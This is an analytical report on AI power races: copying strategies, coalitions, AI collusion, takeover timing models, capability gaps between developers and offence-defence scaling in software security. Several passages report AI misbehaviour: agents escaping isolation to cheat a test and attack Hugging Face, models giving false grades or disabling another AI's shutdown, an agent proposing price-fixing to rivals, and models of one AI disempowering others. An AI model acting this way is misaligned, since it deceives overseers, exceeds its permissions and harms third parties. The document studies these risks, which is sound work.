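Christiano considers alignment failure the most important way the assumption could break down. If people can build very capable AI but cannot make it pursue what they intend, only someone who shares the AI's goals can use it to gain influence. Even with a partial solution, aligned AI might be less competitive than unaligned AI if keeping it safe requires it to act cautiously and wait for human approval.

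### Other ways copying can fail

Christiano lists ten more ways the assumption could fail, several of them due to human weaknesses. People need clean air, food and protection from disease, so an AI that needs none of these could threaten them with a plague, though AI's dependence on power stations and chip factories might be the greater weakness. People are also open to persuasion. If an AI does whatever its owner wants, an opponent can redirect it by changing the owner's mind. The owner could avoid this by talking to people only under strict controls, but few people would accept such a life. Some values may also be easier to spread than others. A simple ideology might win converts faster than a subtle one, and the subtle one's followers could not copy the simple one's success.

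Christiano worries less that each generation may want something different from the one before, or that institutions may pursue goals of their own, such as good short-term statistics. Christiano also considers whether we might be living in a simulation, but sees no particular reason that this would favor one side.

People also care about things other than the distant future. If the AI in Christiano's example spent everything on gaining influence and humans spent only a tenth of what they had, the AI's share of the spending would be 1/(1 + 9.9), or about 9 per cent. Christiano calls this a one-time advantage and suggests that the majority could recover some of the loss by taxing savers. Wei Dai, another writer on AI alignment, replied that even a one-time loss could deprive humanity of much of what the universe has to offer.

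Dai's main objection is that when an aligned AI defers to its users, it respects what they want now, even when they are mistaken, while an unaligned AI plans far ahead without that restraint. Dai compares this to playing chess against a superhuman program. You may see that your opponent is getting better positions, but that does not tell you what to move. Your only option would be to hand every decision to a program of your own that plays to win.

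Christiano replied that an aligned AI would use everything an unaligned AI could discover about gaining influence. Its users would not have to understand each step, only to want useful resources and keep control of them. This answers Dai if people are willing to let AI choose the strategy, but a board that insists on understanding every move would still fall behind. How well copying works therefore depends on whether people have AI they can safely trust with decisions they do not understand.

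People may also refuse to use some strategies that they understand. Dai gave the example of an AI that gains resources by running huge numbers of programs that suffer.

Christiano concludes that the assumption is not strictly true but is a good enough approximation to reason with. One reviewer read the same list and judged it mostly false. Christiano's view seems reasonable when near-equals are gathering wealth, because money and computers serve almost any goal. It is much less reasonable when one actor is far ahead, or when actors can gain by threatening to destroy things.

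### Threats that others cannot mirror

In another of Christiano's examples, 99 per cent of the world's actors want one thing and 1 per cent want another, and the small group threatens to destroy the world unless it gets half. The majority cannot usefully make the same threat, because carrying it out would mean losing its own 99 per cent to deny its opponents their 1 per cent.

Refusing the demand is also risky. If the majority gives in, it keeps half of the world. If it refuses, and the small group carries out its threat with probability *p*, the majority expects to keep 0.99 × (1 − *p*), so refusing is better only if *p* is below about one half. But this calculation leaves out the effect on other small groups, which would learn from a successful threat that threats work. The majority cannot give half of the world to each of them.

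An actor that does not mind ruin can also take risks that others avoid. Christiano did not think such recklessness mattered much, because someone trying to kill everyone is much more likely to succeed than someone who only risks doing so by accident. Dai pointed out that some people want to kill everyone, for example to end all suffering, and could build an AI with that goal. Christiano agreed that this would give them an advantage.

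A hidden actor might attack without first making a threat. One commenter argued that with current technology, a group with even 0.25 per cent of the world's resources would have a good chance of wiping out the rest. The others could in principle destroy the group first, but only if they knew it existed. The commenter gave no evidence for the figure, and the group would also have to survive its own attack. But the point about secrecy is sound, because being able to use the same strategy does not help rivals who learn of the contest only when it is over.

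An actor doesn't have to be the most capable to threaten destruction. A weaker rival with nuclear weapons and little to lose could threaten a leader that wants a functioning world to rule. Such threats can therefore protect the followers as well as endanger them.

### Combining against the leader

A large majority can often stop a minority without having to match its strategy. Another of Taylor's games shows how much a coalition can gain by acting together. Each player names a number from 1 to 1,000, and those who named the most popular number share the prize. If a majority secretly agrees to name the same random number, any outsider has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming it too, so the majority gets nearly the whole prize, far more than its proportional share. But the plan fails if an outsider learns the number, and Taylor notes that it is probably easier for a small coalition to spy on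 a large one than the reverse. A leader that is good at breaking into computers would be especially hard to plot against.

Disagreements among humans make it harder for them to act together. Christiano raises the possibility that unaligned AIs might have goals that are easy to state precisely, which would help them agree on a compromise and act as one. Humans, by contrast, would have to create institutions to govern whatever they won together. Christiano thinks the existing ways of creating such institutions are good enough to keep humans from being at a serious disadvantage.

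Allies do not need to share values, however. The Soviet Union and the Western democracies fought Germany together and became opponents soon afterwards. Rival states or companies could likewise combine against a leader in AI, at least while it threatened them all. But misaligned AIs with different goals could also combine against humans.

### Would AIs side with each other?

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) defines AI collusion as unwanted cooperation between AI systems. This includes competitors that agree to stop competing and AIs whose goals are already compatible but harm everyone else. If the rivals' defensive AIs collude with the leader's AI, the rivals are much less protected than they think.

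Eric Drexler, an engineer known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025) that people can arrange AI systems so that collusion is a losing strategy. Collusion is easiest among a few similar actors who can talk freely, deal with each other repeatedly and carry on if some drop out. He therefore proposes using many different AIs with limited communication. Some would propose plans while others looked for faults in them, and a single honest critic might be enough to expose a deception.

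Suppose a deceptive plan must get past 30 AI reviewers, each with a 10 per cent chance of exposing it. If those chances are independent, the plan gets through about 4 per cent of the time (0.9^30). If the reviewers are copies that all make the same choice, it gets through 90 per cent of the time, however many there are. Drexler accepts that copies should count as a single source of information, and relies on differences between the systems.

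Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned that AI could kill everyone, objected that twenty AIs much smarter than humans would notice that they could all gain by cooperating. They could trust each other because they could predict one another's reasoning, and humans would be left out because they could not. Drexler answered that this does not show every possible arrangement would fail. Many useful AI systems also need not be agents with their own plans. A system that answers one question at a time, with no memory of earlier questions, has little chance to conspire.

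Other commenters argued about what the AIs would gain. If two AIs with different goals removed humans and then tossed a coin for control of the world, each would have a one in two chance of getting what it wanted, which is better than waiting for humans to switch both off. But if humans still have real power, either AI might do as well by joining them against the other. An AI that exposed the plot might also survive while the others were switched off. Which alliance forms then depends on who can make believable promises, and Yudkowsky argues that humans would be bad at judging an AI's promises.

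Having more actors does not always prevent plots either. One commenter, citing *The Dictator's Handbook* by Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, said authoritarian rulers keep their inner circles small because a rebel in a larger circle can more easily find enough allies for a coup. Drexler's argument assumes that a conspiracy needs everyone's silence, but a coup may need only enough participants.

AIs can also collude for ordinary commercial reasons. According to *Agentic Copyright, Data Scraping & AI Governance* (2026), the testing company Andon Labs reported in February 2026 that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had proposed to rival AI agents that they charge the same prices while it was running a simulated vending business. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) notes that collusion can be stable among self-interested agents that deal with each other repeatedly.

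A textbook model shows why repetition and numbers matter. Suppose that *n* sellers share a monopoly profit equally in every round. A seller who undercuts the rest takes the whole profit once and earns nothing afterwards. If each seller values the next round's profit at δ times this round's, colluding pays when

1 / (*n*(1 − δ)) ≥ 1, or δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two sellers can sustain collusion only if δ, the weight they give the next round's profits relative to this round's, is at least 0.5. Twenty sellers need a δ of at least 0.95. In a single round δ is 0, so collusion never pays. This supports Drexler's preference for many actors and one-off decisions, but only where a defector can profit by taking the others' share.

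### How AIs have treated each other so far

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to communicate. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes how the agents worked together to cheat on a test of hacking skill. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. More than 90 per cent of the 533 agents active in the group during the attack quickly joined in.

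Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. They divided up work and developed rules for sharing equipment, although some of their efforts broke down into conflict. Many recognized that their actions were unethical, but they wanted to help their peers and thought the research would be useful. *The Hugging Face Incident*, an anonymous explainer, reports that three of the many agents considered warning humans, and that the investigators found no evidence that any of them tried.

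This is a serious warning for any plan that relies on AIs being unable to talk to each other, but weaker evidence against Drexler's full proposal. The agents came from one company, and many shared an aim because OpenAI had unintentionally given them impossible tasks. None was assigned to expose the others. Wijk and colleagues also found that the agents were mainly trying to fool an automated scorer, so the case shows extensive cooperation between AIs but not a common cause against humanity.

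Experiments have tested more directly whether AIs protect one another. Potter and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models*, gave eight models tasks in which following instructions would lead to another AI's shutdown. In one task, a model graded a money-losing business that another AI ran, and an honest grade would trigger the shutdown. Nobody told the models to protect the other AI, but all eight did so in some tests, for instance by giving false grades or disabling the shutdown. They did so more often for AIs that had been cooperative, in up to 99 per cent of trials.

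*Peer preservation in LLMs*, a replication of this work, tested whether the models were loyal to other AIs in particular. It kept the history of cooperation the same but replaced the AI with a human employee who would lose their job after a low score. Across four models, the human got about as much protection as the AI. The models seem reluctant to harm a colleague of either kind. That is a flaw in an auditor, who must be willing to report a colleague, but it doesn't suggest that AIs see themselves and humans as opposing sides.

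### Are many AIs safer than one?

The philosophers Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein argue that humanity is probably safer with many superintelligent AIs than with one. They suppose that each new AI has a 10 per cent chance of sharing humanity's values. If a single AI defeats all the others, there is a 10 per cent chance that it shares those values. If there are many AIs, about 10 per cent of them will share those values and can advocate for humanity.

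How much this helps depends on how many advocates humanity needs. Suppose twenty equally powerful AIs each have an independent 10 per cent chance of being aligned. The chance that at least one is aligned is 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 per cent. But if humanity needs at least five aligned AIs to survive, the chance falls to about 4 per cent, which is worse than relying on a single AI. With a very large population, the aligned share will almost certainly be close to 10 per cent, so humanity's survival depends almost entirely on whether that share is enough. If the AIs all came from the same template and were either all aligned or all misaligned, having many would be no better than having one.

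Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein add that humans could have influence even when most of the AIs are misaligned, because small states often gain influence by joining coalitions. That works only if the stronger members want something from the weakest. A small state can offer a vote, a port or a military base, but it is less clear what humans could offer superintelligent AIs that no longer needed them.

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein tentatively favour having many AIs. Their main caveat is lasting conflict, because humans could die as bystanders in a long war between AIs, even if many of the AIs were aligned. If such wars are likely enough, gambling on a single AI might be safer. They then model how lag, attack and defence times affect whether one AI or several survive.

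Another objection is that a guard must control much of its surroundings to protect anything. An attacker could cut off the electricity to an AI guarding a house, or destroy its computer from a distance, so the AI would have to watch the power lines and every place from which an attack could come, as well as the door. Doubling a weapon's range quadruples the area from which it can hit the house. If weapons could reach anywhere, the guard would have to watch the whole world, and might have to control it too.

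The objection is strongest where a single attack is decisive and the attacker can stay hidden. Otherwise, backup power and spare computers can reduce the damage, and the fear of punishment can deter distant attackers. Most people already live safely without controlling the power grid, because police forces and other institutions protect it for everyone. AI guards could similarly share the work of protection, but they would need common rules and someone able to enforce them, and their clients would then depend on that enforcer.

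## How large a lead must be to matter

A leader that wants to stop its rivals from catching up must act before they are ready to resist. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's Lag-Attack-Defence model of this race gives a simple rule for how large the lead must be, though the rule rests on some strong assumptions.

### A race between attack and defence

The model has two AIs that both seek power. Each goes through a takeoff, which starts when the AI comes into existence and ends when it is acting on its own and able to plan an attack or a defence. Four lengths of time decide the outcome:

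- *T*, the takeoff time, which is the same for both AIs
- *L*, the lag between the start of the leader's takeoff and the start of the follower's
- *A*, the time the leader then needs to plan and carry out an attack
- *D*, the time the follower needs to plan and carry out a defence

Count from the moment the leader's takeoff begins. The leader can attack at time *T* + *A*. The follower starts *L* later, so its defence is ready at *L* + *T* + *D*. The leader wins outright if its attack comes first:

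*T* + *A* < *L* + *T* + *D*, or *A* < *L* + *D*.

Takeoff time cancels out only if both takeoffs are equally long, because a longer takeoff then delays the attack and the defence equally. If the follower's takeoff were 30 days shorter, perhaps because it learned from the leader's mistakes, the effect would be the same as cutting the lag by 30 days.

Written another way, the leader wins if *L* > *A* − *D*, so its lead must be longer than the extra time attacking takes compared with defending. If defending takes at least as long as attacking, any lead is enough. If an attack requires three years of building factories and the defence requires one, the lead must be more than two years.

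Nobody knows these times in advance, so Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also treat them as normally distributed. In one example, the lag averages 60 days (the unit does not matter), the attack 6 and the defence 3. The leader's margin, *L* + *D* − *A*, then averages 57 days. With standard deviations of 3, 1 and 1, the margin has a standard deviation of √(9 + 1 + 1), or about 3.3 days, so the leader is almost certain to win. In another, the lag averages 15 days, the attack 30 and the defence 3. The margin averages −12 days with a standard deviation of about 4.4, and the leader wins only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

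Much of the certainty in both results comes from the small standard deviations. If those in the second example were 10 days for the lag, 15 for the attack and 2 for the defence, the leader would win about a quarter of the time.

Someone who cannot put numbers on the three times may still be able to rank them. There are six possible orders, and in four of them the leader is sure to win because the lag or the defence alone takes longer than the attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein imagine a person who expects a lag of months, an attack that takes days and a defence that takes about half as long as the attack. This person might give those four orders probabilities of 70, 20, 1 and 1 per cent, for a total of 92 per cent.

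The remaining 8 per cent covers the two orders in which the attack takes longest. The leader can still win in those cases, since an attack that takes 10 days finishes before a lag of 7 days followed by a defence that takes 5. So 92 per cent is a lower bound on the leader's chance of winning, given those guesses. The guesses illustrate the method and are not a forecast, although Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein make a provisional case that attacks will take less time than either defences or the lag.

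### When the actors can choose

In the simple model, the leader always attacks and the follower always defends. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein then let each AI do whatever it expects will best serve its goals. Suppose the leader values victory at 100, leaving its rival alone at 60, and a failed attack at 40. If its chance of victory is *p*, attacking is worth 100*p* + 40(1 − *p*), which is more than 60 when *p* is above one third. If a failed attack would bring ruinous retaliation, valued at −200, *p* has to be above about 87 per cent. If failing is no worse than never attacking, any chance of victory justifies an attack. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failed attacks worse for the attacker, as nuclear weapons already do for anyone who attacks a state that has them.

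The follower could also attack, but its lag would delay it. Its attack would finish before the leader's defence was ready only if *L* + *A* < *D*. If the lag were 15 days and the attack took 6, the leader would have to take more than 21 days to defend itself. The follower would also be undefended while it prepared.

An AI has more reason to defend if it does not know whether it is ahead. Suppose it is sure that six months separate it from its rival but thinks it equally likely to be the leader or the follower. It should then expect its own attack to be less likely to succeed, and its rival to be more likely to attack, than if it knew it was ahead. Secrecy about unreleased AI helps in this one way, because no developer can be sure of being ahead.

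Additional rivals make victory harder because the leader has to beat all of them, so its lead over the closest one is usually the limiting factor. It also has to divide its effort. In the example with a lag of 60 days, an attack time of 6 days and a defence time of 3 days, a leader that can attack only one rival at a time could disable ten equally far behind in 60 days. An eleventh would have its defence ready on day 63, three days before the leader could disable it.

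Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that the two AIs would strike a bargain to avoid war, even though war usually harms both sides. If the follower handed over part of its resources in exchange for peace, the leader would still gain by attacking and would be in a better position to do so. Each side also has reason to lie about its strength. A bargain becomes more likely if the leader would profit from years of trade with the follower, or if something could make the leader keep its word.

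### What the model builds in

Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein define an attack as any action that permanently disempowers a rival that has not mounted a defence. Their model therefore assumes that being first to attack brings lasting victory, and shows only who would be first. Whether any such attack exists is a separate question, and a more important one for a leader facing companies and states with backups, spare computers and armies.

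The model's result depends heavily on whether the damage from attacks is permanent. Suppose each attack takes six days to prepare and destroys only four days of the follower's progress, because the follower restores most of its work from backups. In the example with a lag of 60 days and a defence of 3 days, an uninterrupted follower would be safe on day 63. Under repeated attack, it gains only two days of progress every six days, but it still completes its defence on day 179, about four months later. To stop the follower permanently, each attack would have to destroy at least as much progress as the follower makes between attacks.

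In the model, a completed defence also permanently stops every later attack from every source, which favours the follower. Real defenders fix one flaw and then have to find the next, often in software they have only just installed.

Another assumption is that the follower begins its defence only after its own takeoff, but in practice people can start earlier. If a defence has a head start of *H* days, the leader wins only if *A* < *L* + *D* − *H*. In the example with a lag of 60 days, a head start of 57 days would save the follower. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein suggest building this head start by automating the detection and patching of vulnerabilities. Existing security teams, police forces and armies may amount to a head start of many years against familiar attacks, but none against a new kind.

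Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein do not think the model suits a conflict between AIs and humanity, which they expect to look more like a conventional war. It fits best in computer security, where it originated, and even there it is more useful for identifying which times matter than for predicting a winner.

### From months to multiples of capability

In the simple model, the pace of progress matters only if it changes one of the times. Bostrom thought it mattered a great deal. In one of his examples, which Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein discuss, an AI takes nine months to get from human level to a crossover point, and only three more to reach strong superintelligence. A project with a six-month lead then has a strong superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein accept that the pace could matter if the chance of winning depended on the two sides'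 relative capability.

It can also matter in the simple model. Suppose better AI lets both sides attack and defend *s* times as fast, while the lag stays the same in calendar time. The leader then wins if *A* − *D* < *s* × *L*, so each day of lag has the effect of *s* days at the original speed. In the example, if the lag is exactly 15 days, the attack takes 30 and the defence takes 3, the leader loses at the original speed but wins once *s* is more than 1.8. If faster research shortened the lag by the same factor, the speed-up would not change who wins.

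The most widely used measure of pace comes from METR, an organization that tests AI models. METR estimates each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's mostly software tasks were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, a three-month lead means a time horizon about 1.8 times as long (2^(3/3.6)). If doubling took one month, the same lead would mean a time horizon 8 times as long.

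The doubling time assumed for task length can matter as much as the lead. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail closed ones by about 4.4 months. It converts this lag into a 1.74-fold difference in task length, using a doubling time of 5.5 months for closed models. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, the same lag gives a 2.3-fold difference.

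| Lead | Doubling every 5.5 months | Every 3.6 months | Every month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1.1 times | 1.1 times | 1.6 times |
| Three months | 1.5 times | 1.8 times | 8 times |
| Six months | 2.1 times | 3.2 times | 64 times |

These numbers compare the lengths of tasks AIs can complete, not their power. METR's highest estimate for a public model in November 2026 was 27 hours, so a follower three months behind would manage about 15 hours. Both would usually complete a two-hour task and usually fail at one that took a month. The lead makes the most difference for tasks of intermediate length, and it would be decisive only if one of those tasks won power, such as getting into a rival's computers unnoticed. Even an eightfold difference in task length would not give the leader soldiers, factories or permission to act.

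Equal ratios between time horizons can also represent different increases in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take a human 2 minutes and those that take 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that no measure of AI has units that always represent the same amount of improvement. Scores can rank models without showing how far apart they are.

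The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. When ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty about how long humans need for each task, the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time since 2024 changed more when METR (2026) changed its set of tasks in January, falling from 109 days to 89. At the new rate, a three-month lead means a horizon about 2.0 times as long, up from 1.8.

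The uncertainty for a single model can be very large. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that METR put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. A three-month lead would fall within that interval. Comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than this suggests, because an error in the estimates of how long humans take on the tasks would shift every model's horizon in the same direction.

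Benchmark results may also exaggerate what AI can do in practice. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared horizons estimated from benchmark scores with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At a success rate of 80 per cent, the estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons at OpenAI and 41 times as long as those at Google. If benchmarks exaggerate the leader's and follower's horizons by the same factor, the ratio between them stays the same. But that ratio may not hold outside software. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found the clearest acceleration in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. A lead in those fields may not extend to persuasion or military strategy.

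### How far apart developers are now

Among the best public models, leads are short. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, released on 9 November 2026, set a record of 174. The previous high was 169, by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the new record, according to Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

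On the same index, the average gap between open and closed models is 8 points, or about four months, so 5 points looks like ten weeks of progress. But Anthropic's lead lasted about a week, because OpenAI already had a better model on the way. The score gap between two released models can therefore be a poor guide to the lag between their developers, which is what matters in the Lag-Attack-Defence model. Hong also tried both new models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and neither met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

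Open-weight models roughly show what everyone else can have, because no company can withdraw a model people have already downloaded. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each model's lag as the time since a public closed model first reached the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. At METR's pace, these lags correspond to factors of about 1.8 and 3.1.

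Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on 4 November, but a lag measured this way grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model appears. A leader that could choose when to attack would prefer to do it near the end of that wait, when the lag is longest.

Open-weight models are further behind in computer security. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. A defender who relied on general scores would underestimate an attacker with the best closed model.

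It is hard to say whether the gap between open and closed models is closing. In Mozilla's figures, the time horizons of open models double every 3.9 months and those of closed models every 5.5 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But METR's more recent figure for the best public models is 3.6 months, which is faster than either, so the gap may have stopped closing. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) warn against measuring the gap over several years with one set of benchmarks, because each benchmark suits only the models of its era. When two models both get nearly perfect scores on an old test, the gap between them seems to vanish, even if the better model can do much that the other cannot.

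### How a capability spreads

Followers also benefit from falling costs. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score had been falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs the leader $1 million in computing would cost a follower about $425,000 four months later and $77,000 after a year. Open-weight models also help followers. According to Mozilla, the best open-weight model on 1 September was three points behind the closed leader on another widely used index and cost 60 per cent as much.

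Falling costs limit how long any one capability remains exclusive. A leader whose advantage is a single capability, such as finding a certain kind of software flaw, has perhaps half a year before many others can afford to do the same. But falling costs don't close the gap, because the leader can spend what it saves on running more copies of its AI or training the next one. Cheap AI also reaches would-be attackers, and whether that harms defenders on balance depends on which side gains more from extra effort.

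Access matters as well as price. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the two are the same underlying model. Fable 5.2 is open to all customers, at a lower price than its predecessor, but has strong safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. Organizations must apply to use Mythos 5.2 for security work. An approved defender can therefore use the best public capability immediately, while one that Anthropic turns down might have to wait the six or seven months that open-weight models need to catch up.

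### Models that outsiders cannot test

All the gaps above compare released models, and Raschka notes that developers may have reached the same scores earlier in private. If a leader held back its best model for three months, a 93-day lag would become about six months, and the factor at METR's pace would rise from 1.8 to 3.2. Such delays affect users of open-weight models more than other leading developers, which have unreleased models of their own.

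METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came closest to measuring a hidden lead. Anthropic gave METR access to internal data but redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, in order to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". This suggests that Anthropic takes the risk of being copied seriously. Because of the redactions, outsiders cannot work out the size of the lead from the report.

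METR's published findings are about speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarizes the main one as progress at roughly twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI that helps with the research. A single jump followed by progress at the old rate could explain the scores of Anthropic's released models, but it doesn't fit once the unreleased models are included.

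dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, noticed that two unreleased models on METR's graph had the same dates as public ones and differed from them by 1.6 to 1.7 points. At the graph's recent trend of 29 points a year, that is about three weeks of progress. The evidence is very thin because it rests on guesses about two anonymous models and excludes any that METR was not allowed to show. At most, it is a reason not to assume that the hidden lead must be many months.

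A developer can also get more out of the same model by running it with more computing power. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough estimate that AI companies use their AIs with about 10,000 times as much computing power as ordinary customers do. A rival with only a customer's budget would face this advantage in resources as well as the developer's lead in capability.

The value of a lead of a few months depends on whether progress keeps accelerating. If progress doubled in speed again, a three-month lead would be worth a factor of 3.2 instead of 1.8. A doubling time of one month would require progress 3.6 times as fast as METR measured in November. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026) describes a loop that could produce this acceleration, in which better AI does more research work, which increases the total research effort and leads to better AI.

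Davidson finds the first of these links much stronger than expected. The second is less certain, because research also needs experiments, which require computing power. Progress has already doubled in speed without being limited by computing power, which rules out the most pessimistic views of that limit, but it could still slow progress later. Davidson therefore expects AI to automate its own research sooner than before, but thinks a runaway acceleration afterwards is far from inevitable. If it does happen, followers a few months behind could face a much larger gap in capability even if the delay never grew.

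## When effort on both sides favours the attacker or the defender

The Lag-Attack-Defence model covers which side finishes first, but not how much work each side does. AI lets both sides do far more, because many copies of a model can search software for flaws day and night. If both sides do ten times as much, it is not obvious who gains. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, concluded that extra effort on both sides tends to help the attacker at first and the defender later. Their reasoning suggests how followers might hold off a stronger attacker, though it rests on assumptions that could fail if the attacker has a large lead.

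### Contest success functions

Garfinkel and Dafoe write a contest success function as

E[*S*] = *F*(*A*, *D*),

where *A* is what the attacker invests, *D* is what the defender invests, and E[*S*] is the attacker's expected success. Success might mean territory captured or the number of computers broken into. Investment might mean money, or a measure of capability such as the number of flaws a team can find.

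Economists often model an attacker's chance of success as *A*/(*A* + *D*), where *A* is the attacker's spending and *D* is the defender's. An attacker who spends $3 million against a defender's $1 million succeeds 75 per cent of the time, and so does one who spends $6 million against $2 million. Only the ratio matters, so the chance of success stays the same if both sides increase their spending by the same proportion. Some older definitions of the offence-defence balance are based on this assumption and use a single ratio, such as 3:1.

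Garfinkel and Dafoe object that the ratio an attacker needs can depend on the size of the contest. If a country can afford a wall along only half of its border, an invader can go around it, so completing the wall makes it much more than twice as useful.

Their simplified model of an invasion works the same way. A border has ten points, each with room for one unit of attacking troops. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so it spreads its troops evenly. The attacker concentrates its troops, sending one unit to each point it attacks, and loses two soldiers for every defender there. If both sides have one unit, a tenth of a unit guards each point and 0.8 units break through. With two or three units each, 1.2 units break through. With four, 0.8 units break through, and with five, none do, because the half unit guarding each point can stop the one unit that fits there.

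When both sides' effort grows, the defender benefits only if it can eventually cover every point, and in some kinds of conflict it probably can't. Suppose a ship fires two interceptors at each incoming missile, and each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting. Four per cent of the missiles get through, which is an average of 0.4 if the attacker fires 10, and 40 if both sides fire a hundred times as many. To close every gap, the ship would need a solid wall of interceptors, which would get in each other's way. Garfinkel and Dafoe think defensive drones might do better, since they can hover and coordinate, but the two are far from certain of this.

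### The search for zero-days

Software is more like the border than the ship. Suppose a program has *N* flaws. The attacker finds *A* of them at random, the defender finds *D* at random, and the defender patches everything it finds. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is

min(*N*, *A*) × (*N* − min(*N*, *D*)) / *N*.

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed *N*. The rest is the share of flaws that the defender has missed. With ten flaws, the formula gives these results:

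| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days if the attacker makes equal effort | Zero-days if the attacker makes triple the effort |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When the two sides make equal effort, the attacker does best if each finds half of the flaws, because beyond that point they increasingly find the same ones. An attacker who makes triple the effort does much better at first. But once it has found all ten flaws, more effort doesn't help it, and each flaw the defender finds leaves it one fewer to exploit. A defender who finds all ten is safe from any attacker. If this were realistic, a follower could protect its software from a far more capable leader without ever catching up.

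The defender has to find almost every flaw. If each side finds nine of a program's ten flaws, the attacker has a 90 per cent chance of holding the one the defender missed, and one zero-day may be all it needs. If each side finds 990 flaws in a program with 1,000, the attacker can still expect to hold about ten zero-days.

*Vulnerabilities and exploits*, a 2026 essay on AI and hacking, guesses that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model released to selected defenders, together with earlier tools, found 70 to 80 per cent of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. Many of these flaws were easy to spot, but nobody had looked for them. If the guess is right, that code is past the halfway point, and equal extra effort by both sides now helps its defenders. But if both sides had independently found 75 per cent, the attacker would still hold almost a fifth of all the severe flaws as zero-days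 (0.75 × 0.25).

The defender's gains also depend on its effort growing along with the attacker's. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) applies Garfinkel and Dafoe's ideas to organizations that are slow to adopt new defences. In the example with ten flaws, if the defender keeps finding two while the attacker goes from finding two to finding ten, the defender would face 8 zero-days instead of 1.6. Such an organization never reaches the stage at which growing effort on both sides helps it, unless someone else secures the software it uses.

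### When both sides find the same flaws

Garfinkel and Dafoe's formula assumes that the attacker and defender find flaws independently of each other. They note that if both sides find the same flaws more often than chance would predict, the defender benefits, because a flaw that both sides find does not become a zero-day.

Before AI was good at finding flaws, different people only sometimes found the same one. Lawfare's *What You See Is What You Get* put the rediscovery rate at 10 to 15 per cent, rising to 23 per cent in one year for the Android phone system. Rediscovery now seems to be more common. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, a developer, as saying that the security team for the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, had for the first time begun to receive reports of the same flaw from different people every day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says AI bug reports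 have made the Linux security mailing* reported that in May 2026 the creator of Linux blamed such duplicates on researchers who run the same AI tools on the same code.

These reports do not prove that AI tools find the same flaws more often than they would by chance, because the number of reports has also risen sharply, and more searching produces more duplicates on its own. Still, two people who run the same model on the same code will probably find many of the same flaws.

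How much this helps depends on who has the better AI. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, contrasts two possibilities. In the first, each side draws at random from a pool of flaws and attack methods, so even a weak attacker may find something that a strong defender has missed. If the defender has found a million flaws, 99.9 per cent of the total, an attacker who finds only a thousand can still expect to have one that works. In the second, the stronger AI finds everything the weaker one finds, and more, so a weaker attacker finds nothing that the defender has missed.

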